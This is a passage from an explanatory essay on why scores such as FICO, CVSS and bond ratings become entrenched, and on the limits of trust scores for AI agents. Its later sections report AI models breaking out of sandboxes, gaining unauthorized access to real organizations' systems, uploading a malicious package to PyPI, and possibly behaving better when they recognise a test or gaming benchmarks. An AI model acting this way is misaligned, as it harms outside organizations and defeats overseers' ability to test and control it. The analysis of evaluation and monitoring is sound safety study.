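A score becomes hard to replace for three main reasons. A law, or a buyer too large to refuse, may require a particular score by name. Companies may have written the score into contracts and software, so switching means changing thousands of agreements and programs. Or everyone may depend on one supplier, with nobody ready to take over if it raises its price or falls behind. Each problem needs a different remedy. An agency can repeal a rule in a day, but programs built to use a FICO score will still need one until companies rewrite them.

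Some of this difficulty comes with any standard. Lenders who make 30-year loans want a score that keeps its meaning, and FICO promises mortgage lenders that a score they adopt now "will be the same score 20 years from now." The difficulty becomes harmful when a better score exists and users can't switch to it.

### Thirty years of one mortgage score

A lender that plans to sell a home loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has to meet their conditions. Their recommendation of the FICO score in the 1990s hardened into a requirement. For decades, according to FHFA's *Credit Scores*, they accepted scores from only one model, now known as Classic FICO. (FHFA is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates both companies.)

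The requirement entrenched the old version of FICO's score, shutting out FICO's own improvements as well as its rivals. FICO says it spent more than a decade promoting newer versions, including FICO Score 8 and FICO Score 9, to the regulator and the two companies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Congress orders FHFA to set up a process for approving other scores |
| August 2019 | FHFA publishes its rule for that process |
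| October 2022 | FHFA approves VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, and plans to require both on every loan |
| January 2025 | FHFA drops its target of late 2025 and sets no new date |
| July 2025 | FHFA decides to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac start accepting VantageScore loans from approved lenders |
| September 2026 | They open VantageScore to all their lenders |
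| September 2028 | Target date for opening FICO 10T to all lenders and retiring Classic FICO |

Nearly eight years passed between the law and the first change in what lenders could use. Three and a half years before that change, FHFA had found that both new models met its standards for accuracy, and it considers them better predictors of default than the old one.

Much of the delay came from the score's users. FHFA held forums and ran a survey that drew almost a thousand responses, and lenders asked for more data and more time. Inman's *Rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back* (2025) recounts that in October 2023 FHFA planned to require the new models and retire Classic FICO at the end of 2025. The agency gave up that date after more feedback from the industry. The policy then changed abruptly when FHFA's new director, Bill Pulte, announced the move to lender choice in a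 121-character post on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bill Pulte’s Move to Fix Credit Scores Risks Hurting Homebuyers* (2025).

The rollout began with 21 lenders (MBA Newslink, *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*) and had reached 50 when Pulte removed the limit. According to VantageScore, its score was the only one on more than 9% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bundled for investors between May and August (National Mortgage Professional, *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul*, 2026). *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system carried a VantageScore in September. The 37% figure is higher partly because an application can carry both a VantageScore and a FICO score.

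FICO 10T is further behind. Pilot lenders are expected to deliver the first loans in December 2027, with a limited rollout in April 2028, though FHFA warns that these dates may change. The announcement of 24 November 2026 also set September 2028 as the target for retiring Classic FICO (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). If FHFA meets that target, Classic FICO will have stayed in use for ten years after the passage of the law meant to open the market.

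### Everything built on the old number

Replacing a credit score takes more than permission to use a new one. Before FICO 10T can be used, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their partners have to update underwriting software, loan delivery systems, prices and the rules for mortgage insurers. A study that VantageScore promotes, by the consultancy Deep Future Analytics, assumed that switching would cost a small lender $50,000 and a large one up to $1 million.

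FICO presents the difficulty of replacing its score as a reason to keep using it. It says that lenders, insurers and investors decide how much capital to hold against losses using factors based on how Classic FICO performed through the 2007–2009 recession, and that rating agencies do much the same. Anyone using a competitor's score would therefore probably need to hold more capital, because nobody knows how that score would perform in another crisis.

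This is a fair point, but it also applies to FICO 10T. Both new models use trended data, which records how a borrower's balances change over time. FHFA says this data is reliably available from all three credit bureaus only from April 2013, so nobody can properly test either model on the 2008 crash. If a score must perform well through a crash before it is accepted, no new score can qualify until another crash happens.

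Bond investors have been looking for a way around this. *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) describes efforts to compare the new scores with Classic FICO, or to adopt temporary rating policies until more data arrives. A table that converts the new scores to Classic FICO makes them easier to accept, but it also keeps Classic FICO as the standard for loans that were never scored with it.

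### What the score costs

A supplier whose customers can't leave can raise its price. Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating FICO, says the royalty it collects on each mortgage score rose from $0.60 to $10 in five years, including a doubling from $4.95 in 2026. He blames rules that for nearly three decades required lenders to use FICO scores if they wanted to sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senator Hawley Investigating FICO Credit Score Pricing Practices* (2026). The Community Home Lenders of America, whose members pay for the scores, gives matching figures of $1.80 for a set of three in late 2022 and $30 now. Equifax (2025) accuses FICO of "flexing its monopoly pricing power," but Equifax owns a third of VantageScore, a FICO competitor.

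FICO replies that $10 is the average price the credit bureaus were already charging resellers per score in 2025, so lenders need not pay more. This is compatible with the senator's figures, since FICO can double its own share by taking over the bureaus' mark-up. FICO also says that old contracts with the bureaus kept its royalty almost flat for decades. Finally, it calls the cost trivial. By its own figures, total closing costs average about $6,000, so three scores at $10 each come to 0.5% of that.

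Lenders can instead pay $4.95 per score and a further $33 per score if the loan closes. FICO describes this as a 50% reduction. For one borrower with three scores, the arithmetic is less flattering:

| Pricing option | Loan closes | Loan doesn't close |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per score | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| $4.95 per score, plus $33 per score at closing | $113.85 | $14.85 |

A lender that scores each applicant once would save money only if fewer than about 15% of applicants got a loan. But the closing fee replaces separate charges for reissuing a score, so a lender that needs the same scores several times could save money even if more of its applicants got loans.

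The dispute also includes a much larger figure, CHLA's $540, which is the total cost of credit reports for one closed loan, including repeat orders, up from roughly $50 in 2022. National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Called Out For Hefty Price Hikes* (2026) mistakenly presented it as the average fee for pulling a score. FICO made the same mistake when it replied that the bureaus must account for the $510 above its own $30. Even so, a couple who needed two rounds of scores would generate only $120 in FICO royalties, so most of the $540 goes elsewhere.

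Some of it goes to the three credit bureaus, whose reports are also required. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac generally require a report from each bureau, whichever score the lender uses. Pulte says he is seriously considering requiring only two reports and is studying whether one would be enough. National Mortgage Professional points out that buying fewer reports could save more than changing the score.

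### How far the mandate protected FICO

FICO argues that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted a score that was already the industry standard. It says that about 99% of the FICO scores used in credit decisions are for something other than making mortgages, and that most mortgage lenders outside the two companies' system also choose it. This is good evidence that the mandate didn't create FICO's position. The mandate may still have protected that position, and the best test is what happened when the mandate ended.

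VantageScore quickly won some business. Equifax and TransUnion cut the price of a VantageScore for mortgages to about $1, and FICO began offering its newer score free with the old one. Equifax (2026) has extended the $1 price to the end of 2028 and says nearly 2,000 lenders are adopting VantageScore. The mandate therefore seems to have been keeping competition out. But an independent company might not be able to match the $1 price, because the bureaus that own VantageScore also sell the reports every lender has to buy.

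Estimates of the savings vary with their assumptions. Deep Future Analytics first estimated savings of nearly $649 million in the first year, assuming a FICO score costs $10 and a VantageScore costs $4.33. It later estimated more than $930 million if every lender switched. FICO told National Mortgage News (*FHFA VantageScore savings sized up, FICO expands in mortgage*) that the first study used false prices and left out investors, insurers and rating agencies. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expect the new scores to raise costs, which VantageScore disputes.

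The argument over price was still going on in December. Sexton (2026), in *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time*, reports that a lenders' group had written to FICO asking for more time and said its members lacked answers, and that FICO said the letter was based on misunderstandings.

### Picking the better of two scores

When credit scores compete, a lender can get two scores for a borrower and submit whichever is higher. Even if each score is right on average, the higher of the two will usually be too high.

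Suppose two scores measure the same borrower, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Since that average is unbiased, the higher score overstates the true value by half the gap between them, on average.

Standard deviation of the gap = 20 × √2 ≈ 28.3 points

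Average size of the gap = 28.3 × √(2 ÷ π) ≈ 22.6 points

Average overstatement = 22.6 ÷ 2 ≈ 11.3 points

On the illustrative scale used earlier, 20 points double the odds of repayment. A borrower with real odds of about 20 to 1, or a 4.7% chance of default, would on average have a score of 600, which is supposed to mean odds of 30 to 1 and a 3.2% chance of default. This happens without anyone lying or either scoring company making its model more lenient.

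Real scores don't have independent errors, because both models read the same credit files, and a mistake in the file pushes both the same way. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the overstatement shrinks by about 30%. A third score makes it larger:

| What the lender submits | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The only score | 0 | 0 |
| The higher of two | 11.3 | 8.0 |
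| The highest of three | 16.9 | 12.0 |

Lenders notice the gaps. Desmond Smith, an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, told *Mortgage Professional America* that the company had seen many people, perhaps thousands, with a FICO score of around 642 and a VantageScore of around 708. With the invented errors above, VantageScore would exceed FICO by that much for about one borrower in 100. The higher score means a lower upfront fee, which Smith says saves people thousands of dollars. Ali Ault, a loan officer who also runs a credit-score company, says that people with long credit histories tend to do worse on VantageScore. A lender free to choose would submit VantageScore for the borrowers Smith describes and FICO for those with long credit histories.

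Some of these gaps are justified. VantageScore 4.0 counts rent payments when they are on file, so 708 may be the more accurate score for a reliable tenant. But the lender picks the higher score whether or not it is more accurate, and for some borrowers the extra points will be a mistake.

Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, examined the problem using Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans that had both scores, and concluded that the two companies would take on more risk within each score range while collecting lower fees. They would have to raise their fees to bring in the same revenue from the same loans, and borrowers would pay more. *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana, 2026), a later Milliman paper that extends the analysis to three scores, reports that other industry researchers have reproduced the effect. On FHFA's current timetable, the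 three-score period would be short and open to few lenders, lasting from the pilot in December 2027 until Classic FICO retires.

Raising fees would correct for the average overstatement, but lenders would still have a reason to buy both scores. If Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac treated every score as 11 points too high, a lender that bought only one would pay too much in fees. If every lender bought both to avoid this, a reform meant to cut the cost of scores would double the number sold.

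FHFA's 2022 plan would have avoided the selection problem by requiring both new scores on every loan. With the errors in the example, the average of two scores is unbiased, and its typical error is 14 points instead of 20. But the plan would also have guaranteed both companies a sale on every loan, giving neither much reason to cut its price. The agency later chose price competition and accepted the selection problem. It requires one model for all borrowers on the same loan and says it will add other safeguards as needed. In September 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aligned their fees across the two models, but a lender is still better off submitting whichever score earns the lower fee.

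### The card industry's pass mark

CVSS is hard to replace partly because private contracts depend on it. Shops that accept payment cards agree to follow a security standard from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card networks founded in 2006. Many must have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems at least once every three months. A scan normally fails if it finds even one flaw with a CVSS base score of 4.0 or higher.

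That pass mark, 4.0, is the bottom of the medium band, so the test is strict. A shop with Heartbleed, which scores 5.0, would fail, although the same score set no deadline under CISA's 2019 directive. Very few flaws in the KEV catalogue score below 4.0. But most flaws that nobody attacks also score above 4.0, so the pass mark does little to help a shop decide what to fix first.

The council's scanning guide also makes exceptions. A flaw that only lets an attacker take a service offline doesn't fail the scan, while certain weaknesses, such as those that let an attacker insert commands into a database, fail it whatever their score. A flaw rated 7.5 can pass while one rated 4.3 can fail. These exceptions correct for cases where severity is a poor guide to the danger to card data, and each one makes it easier to keep the score than to replace it.

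EPSS, the daily forecast of attacks, would identify urgent flaws better than a severity score, but it would be awkward as a pass mark. A shop that changed nothing could pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday because attackers had become interested in an old flaw. The two sides of a contract need a test they can still agree on next month, so a severity score that rarely changes suits them better.

### When the supplier falls behind

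The scanning guide tells scanning companies to use the NVD's scores where they exist. A private contract between a shop and its bank therefore depends on scores that NIST produces for free. The weakness of this arrangement is NIST's limited capacity to produce them.

A backlog of flaws awaiting analysis built up from early 2024, and NIST never cleared it, even after a record year of analysis in 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. When the agency stopped trying to analyze everything that April, it moved every backlogged flaw published before 1 March into a category called "Not Scheduled". (Flaws in the KEV catalogue were never in the backlog, because NIST had always handled them first.)

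NIST's analysts supply lists of affected products as well as severity scores. If a product list is missing, a scanner that relies on it may not connect a new flaw with the machines that have it. If the score is missing, a rule to fix everything above 7 doesn't cover the flaw, and a badly written program may treat the blank as zero. NIST concedes that its new criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and lets users request an analysis by email. That helps a security team that already suspects a flaw is important, but not software that simply waits for a score.

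NIST's decision to stop routinely adding a second severity score saves duplicate work, but it removes a check. The two scores often disagreed, and readers lose that sign of uncertainty when there is only one. If the remaining score comes from the company that made the product, rating a flaw 3.9 instead of 4.0 can spare the company's customers a failed payment card security scan.

CVSS can survive a struggling supplier of scores better than the FICO score could, because its method is public. Scanning companies can calculate a missing CVSS score themselves, as the card industry's guide requires, and CISA already fills some gaps, whereas only FICO can determine someone's FICO score. The CVSS method is harder to replace than any one supplier. CISA dropped severity-based deadlines for federal agencies with a single directive, BOD 26-04, but this did not change the card industry's pass mark or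 anyone else's contracts.

### Taking bond ratings out of the law

The US has also tried the most direct remedy for a legal mandate, deleting it. A bond rating is a letter grade for how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. By 2008, federal rules used these grades to decide which bonds many banks and investment funds could hold. Rating agencies had given their top grade to mortgage bonds that then collapsed, and institutions had bought those bonds partly because the rules treated them as safe.

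Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to review its rules within a year, remove references to credit ratings, and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness. The agencies largely complied, but slowly. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing references in June 2023.

Regulators found it harder to replace credit ratings than to delete mentions of them from the rules. Banks may now buy a bond if they judge for themselves that the issuer has an "adequate capacity" to pay. They may still consult ratings, and a small bank without analysts has few alternatives. For the debt of foreign governments, bank regulators replaced ratings with another outside score, the country risk classifications of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their rules generally treated rich members as free of risk unless they had recently defaulted.

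The ratings business hardly shrank. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still account for about 95% of outstanding ratings, because investors' own contracts and internal rules still mention them. When the Federal Reserve set up an emergency programme to buy company bonds in 2020, it used the big agencies' ratings to decide which companies qualified. The programme was a temporary lending measure, not a standing regulation, but it shows that officials turn to these ratings when they have to sort thousands of borrowers in a few weeks.

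A replacement can also be worse than the rating. State insurance regulators, whom section 939A doesn't cover, had made a similar change in 2009, replacing ratings of mortgage bonds with modelled losses. The new method probably forecast average losses more accurately. But the economists Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that it removed the extra capital the old rules had made insurers hold in case losses on those bonds were higher than expected, and that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded bonds.

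### Early signs in agent scores

No US law seems to require a shop to check an AI agent's trust score, and no buyer as large as Fannie Mae insists on one. The clearest early sign of entrenchment is in network software. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* describes how Fastly, one of Experian's partners, checks an agent's identity, authority, intent and payment details before the agent's request reaches the shop. Akamai joined Experian's programme in May. F5, another network company, has built Skyfire's identity tokens into its bot defences, and the payment company Nuvei has announced a separate registry with risk scores.

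Checking at the gateway makes sense because it stops an attack before it does harm. But a shop never sees the orders its gateway refuses, whereas a lender at least knows when it has rejected an applicant. The shop therefore can't tell how many of the refused orders were honest, and it has little reason to revisit a default threshold. If a company as large as Cloudflare adopted one rater's score by default, that score could become a standard without any shop having compared it with another score.

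The article warns that companies will end up paying for every query to a registry they can't audit or leave. The warning is partly a sales pitch, because the article's author offers a competing record of trust decisions and is looking for partners. "No exit path" is also too strong for a market that is less than a year old and has several registries. Some of the article's own evidence points the other way. Web Bot Auth, an open method that Cloudflare developed, proves who sent a request and deliberately leaves out reputation, and Amazon's cloud firewall, Akamai and Vercel already use it. Visa has published its protocol too. Identity checks built on open methods should be fairly easy to replace.

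A conduct score will be harder to replace if the rater keeps the behaviour records to itself. VantageScore could challenge FICO because the credit bureaus hold the data and can run any formula on it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could then publish both companies' new scores for millions of old loans, and lenders could compare them before switching. If a registry owns both the records and the formula, a rival has no data to run its own formula on. An agent that moved to the rival would also lose its history.

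Contracts are also beginning to refer to outside assessments. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs took out an insurance policy covering what its AI agents do, based on a certificate under the AIUC-1 standard and more than 5,000 simulated attacks. This is only one policy, and it relies on a certificate rather than a score. But if insurers start pricing policies by one assessment, operators will have to buy that assessment whatever they think of it, much as lenders bought Classic FICO.

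With many raters, an agent's operator could still choose the most favorable score. Suppose a shop accepts a score from any of five raters, each with an independent error of 20 points. If the operator presents the highest score, it would overstate the agent by about 23 points on average, twice as much as the higher of two scores would. The shop could prevent this by naming one rater in advance, but it might become dependent on that rater. It could also name two and average their scores, which costs more but lets it drop either one.

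## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it fails

The case for agent trust scores is largely an argument from precedent: one number helped lenders deal with strangers, so it should help shops deal with unfamiliar software. This argument depends on four premises:

1. The thing scored stays the same long enough for its record to matter.
2. Failures are common enough, and visible enough, for raters to learn from them.
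3. One subject's failure is largely independent of another's.
4. The score attaches to someone who can take responsibility.

| Premise | Borrowers | Software flaws | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Mostly holds | Holds | Often fails within months |
| Common, visible failures | Holds | Partly holds | Holds for ordinary mistakes, not for rare disasters |
| Independence | Holds outside recessions | Holds between flaws, not between machines | Often fails |
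| Responsibility | Holds | Fails, with little harm | Depends on what the rater scores |

### What a record is worth after an update

US credit bureaus can generally report a missed payment for seven years. The borrower is still the same person, usually with similar habits, though a divorce or a lost job can change someone's finances quickly. A software flaw is even more stable, because the faulty code in a given version never changes. FIRST publishes new EPSS forecasts every day because attackers' interest in a flaw does change.

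An agent can keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it. Three versions of Claude Mythos came out in five months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November.

Behaviour can change a great deal between versions. In one test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computer environment meant to be sealed off) and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, the June model, did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, the November model, in 3.1%. A rater still using the Mythos 5 result for Mythos 5.2 would have given a rate more than 12 times too high. Claude Opus 5.5, from a different product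 line, had a rate of 3.3%, so it was a much better guide to Mythos 5.2 than Mythos 5 was. The weakened sandbox made misbehaviour easy, so none of these rates apply to ordinary work.

Some of the improvement may not carry over to real use, because Mythos 5.2 also more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic and the UK's AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in a separate set of AISI tests because of improved training or because they recognized the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

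A simple calculation shows how an update can reduce the value of a good record. Suppose an agent has mishandled 0.1% of its orders, and its operator then installs an update that has a 10% chance of raising the rate to 5%:

Expected failure rate = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

That is about six times the rate in the agent's record. Even a perfect record would lower the expected rate only to 0.5%, because the old version's orders provide no evidence about whether the update went wrong.

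A new model can make an agent's record out of date. So can new tools, wider credentials and weaker controls, according to Hsu and colleagues, who propose reliability profiles for agents in finance. An agent that can only read data in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts.

Changes in human supervision also matter. If a person approved every action, a clean record partly reflects that person's care. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A company can also insert harmless but incorrect actions to see whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer approves everything without looking, the agent has effectively been unsupervised.

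An earlier model's record is useful evidence about a new version, but weaker than evidence from the new version itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that severe, pervasive misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists as a limitation that behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

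Busy agents can rebuild a record quickly after an update. One that handles 1,000 orders a day has 1,000 new results within a day, while a borrower needs years to build a comparable history. A rater could therefore start a new record for each version. It would need to keep the old ones visible, or an operator could erase a bad one by releasing a trivial update.

### How much a clean record proves

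Lenders have plenty of failures to learn from. If 30 loans are repaid for every one that defaults, a million loans produce about 32,000 defaults. Attacks on software are harder to see, but sensors detect enough of them to train EPSS.

Agents also make many ordinary mistakes, and a rater with access to chargeback records could probably forecast those well. Rare, serious failures, such as an agent sending a shop's whole customer list to a stranger, are harder to forecast. A rater may never have seen an agent do this, and has to decide how much a run of clean tests should reassure it.

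Suppose an agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
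|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the agent fails once, the total rises to about 47,000. And 1 in 10,000 isn't a very strict standard for a serious failure, because at that rate an agent that handles 1,000 orders a day would fail about once every ten days.

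Software can easily run 30,000 short tests, but checking the results may take longer. A person who spends five minutes on each record would need 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The model may be replaced before the review is finished, as Mythos 5.1 was replaced by Mythos 5.2 after about ten weeks.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent. A thousand rewordings of one task may provide little more evidence than the original. The rule further assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (d × n), so a grader that misses half doubles the number of tests needed to 60,000. If nobody knows d, the clean tests don't establish any bound.

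METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a related doubt about Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

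In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but it relied partly on later evidence, including its own tests, and found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no". In both cases, a rating of "low risk" would have matched METR's best guess but wouldn't have shown readers how weak the evidence was. These reviews concern catastrophes, so they don't cast doubt on whether someone can measure how often an agent makes ordinary errors, such as buying the wrong headphones.

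Better evidence may be hard to get because the measurement methods are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

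Serious failures can also go unnoticed for months. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January. A rater that computed a score in June would have recorded none of these failures.

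### When thousands of agents fail together

A lender with 10,000 loans can usually forecast its losses well, because one borrower's missed payment seldom causes another's. These forecasts fail in a recession, when many people lose their jobs at once. Machines that run the same flawed software are even less independent. Heartbleed, for example, exposed about half a million websites at the same time. CVSS can handle shared flaws because it rates the flaw itself, and one CVE entry covers every machine that has it. If each AI agent had its own trust score, a shared fault would be scattered across thousands of separate records.

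Agents built on one model share its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page may therefore fool many of them in the same way, and a bad update may reach them all on the same day. Consider 1,000 agents that each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day:

| | Independent failures | Completely shared failures |
|---|---|---|
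| Average number failing per day | 10 | 10 |
| Most days | 7 to 13 fail | None fail |
| All 1,000 fail | Practically never | One day in 100 |

Each agent should get the same score in both columns, since its own chance of failure is the same. But a shop that can handle ten bad orders a day might not survive a thousand. It would need to know how many of its customers' agents use the same model, which no individual score can show.

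Correlation also reduces how much a rater can learn from a large group. A standard formula in survey statistics estimates how many independent subjects a correlated group is worth:

Equivalent number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents' results, testing 1,000 agents gives about as much information as testing ten independent ones. One benefit of this correlation is that a fault found in one agent is a useful warning about the rest, whereas one borrower's default reveals little about other borrowers.

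Agents can share a platform as well as a model. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on a single internal platform. Hsu and colleagues warn that a compromised tool or overly broad permissions on such a platform would affect every agent at once, yet wouldn't show up in any agent's own profile. They therefore propose a separate profile for the platform. If the platform broke its stated limits, the profiles of all the agents that depend on it would become void.

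A shared testing environment can also cause failures across different models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that all four of its incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The models included Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 4.6.

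Using agents from several vendors should help, but perhaps less than a shop would expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were 2025 models answering test questions, so the exact figure may not apply to today's agents.

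Suppose two agents each miss 10% of fake listings. Both will miss 1% of the fake listings if their errors are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A second agent still helps in the correlated case, but far less than it would if the errors were independent.

### Model, product, operator or transaction

A credit score describes a borrower, who can raise it by paying on time and suffers if it falls. CVSS scores a software flaw, which can't take responsibility for anything, but this does little harm because the people who use the score can install a fix. A rater of AI agents could score at least four things.

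| Thing scored | What the score is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Finding weaknesses shared by many agents | Each product's safeguards, tools and permissions |
| Agent product | Choosing which product to buy | How a particular customer has set it up |
| Operator | Judging who will prevent or pay for damage | Differences between the operator's agents |
| Single transaction | Deciding whether to accept one order | How the agent behaves the rest of the time |

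A trust score for a model is too broad for many decisions because the same model can be released with different safeguards and access rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for direct access to Mythos.

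A score for one product can cover several models. When Fable blocks a risky cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec, so the mix of models behind the product changed along with the main model. A customer's settings can also change a product, which is why Hsu and colleagues assess each deployment, meaning a particular model with its tools, permissions, controls and named owner.

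The operator is the closest equivalent to a borrower. It can compensate a customer, buy insurance and fix its agents, and a court can hold it liable. Its record also survives a model update. But a company with a hundred good agents and one dangerous one could still have an excellent average score, so an operator score works best alongside evidence about the specific deployment. An operator can also close down and start again under a new name more easily than a person can take on a new identity.

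Responsibility is harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation should assign responsibility and authority as well as work. They warn that in a long chain each agent may become an "unthinking router", passing on a request that looks harmless without checking whether it still matches what the user wanted. Hsu and colleagues give a related example, in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it. No single agent can do the whole job, so scoring each one separately could miss a danger that arises only when they act together.

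A transaction score avoids some of this, because it estimates whether a specific order, from a specific device and within a specific spending limit, is safe. Card companies have scored individual payments for fraud since the 1990s, and that may be a closer precedent for the headphone order than the FICO score. But a transaction score gives an operator less incentive to improve its agents unless someone also tracks how the orders turn out. The most useful combination for the shop is probably a transaction score and an operator it can hold to account.

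### Where agents are easier to score than people

Supporters of agent scores can fairly reply that a rater can study an agent in ways no lender can study a borrower. The rater can run the same test repeatedly, record every step and, with enough access, examine what happens inside the model.

Repeated tests can reveal failures that one test would probably miss. AISI gave Mythos 5 the same cybersecurity challenge 43 times, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine runs, the model went beyond the intended limits in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a single run would have shown no violation 79% of the time, and a rater would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

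Researchers can also change one detail of an AI agent's situation and run the model again, which a lender can't do with a borrower. During one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. It went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, then let the model continue from there. Anthropic found that the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. This counts against the explanation that it had just misunderstood where it was.

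Complete logs let a rater look for failures that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, and software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The wider search covered far more than any credit investigation could, but the first search shows that a large log is useful only if people search the right part of it. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of Claude models, so it could have overlooked some of the same problems they did.

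Looking inside the model is the most distinctive advantage in assessing AI agents, and the least mature. It can reveal something the model never wrote down, but it still depends on a judgement about what the internal signals mean. The Mythos 5.2 audit looked for test awareness this way and relied on a judge to score each record from 1 to 10, as cheema describes.

These advantages hold best for common failures in a fixed version of an agent, tested on realistic tasks. An operator could run thousands of simulated headphone orders before each release and get a good estimate of how often the agent picks the wrong product. These tests would partly make up for the new version's short history, but they would help much less with a failure that happens once in a million orders, or one that disappears when the model detects that it is being tested.

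The advantages also go mainly to whoever has access. A shop can't rerun a visiting agent or read its logs, and an outside rater usually can't see inside the model. Even with extensive access to non-public information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to protect confidential information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but outsiders had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

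## Institutional designs that limited the damage

METR had excellent access at Anthropic but was unable to show its evidence. To find weak points like this in any rating system, it helps to ask who supplies the evidence, who issues the verdict, who pays, and who can correct a mistake.

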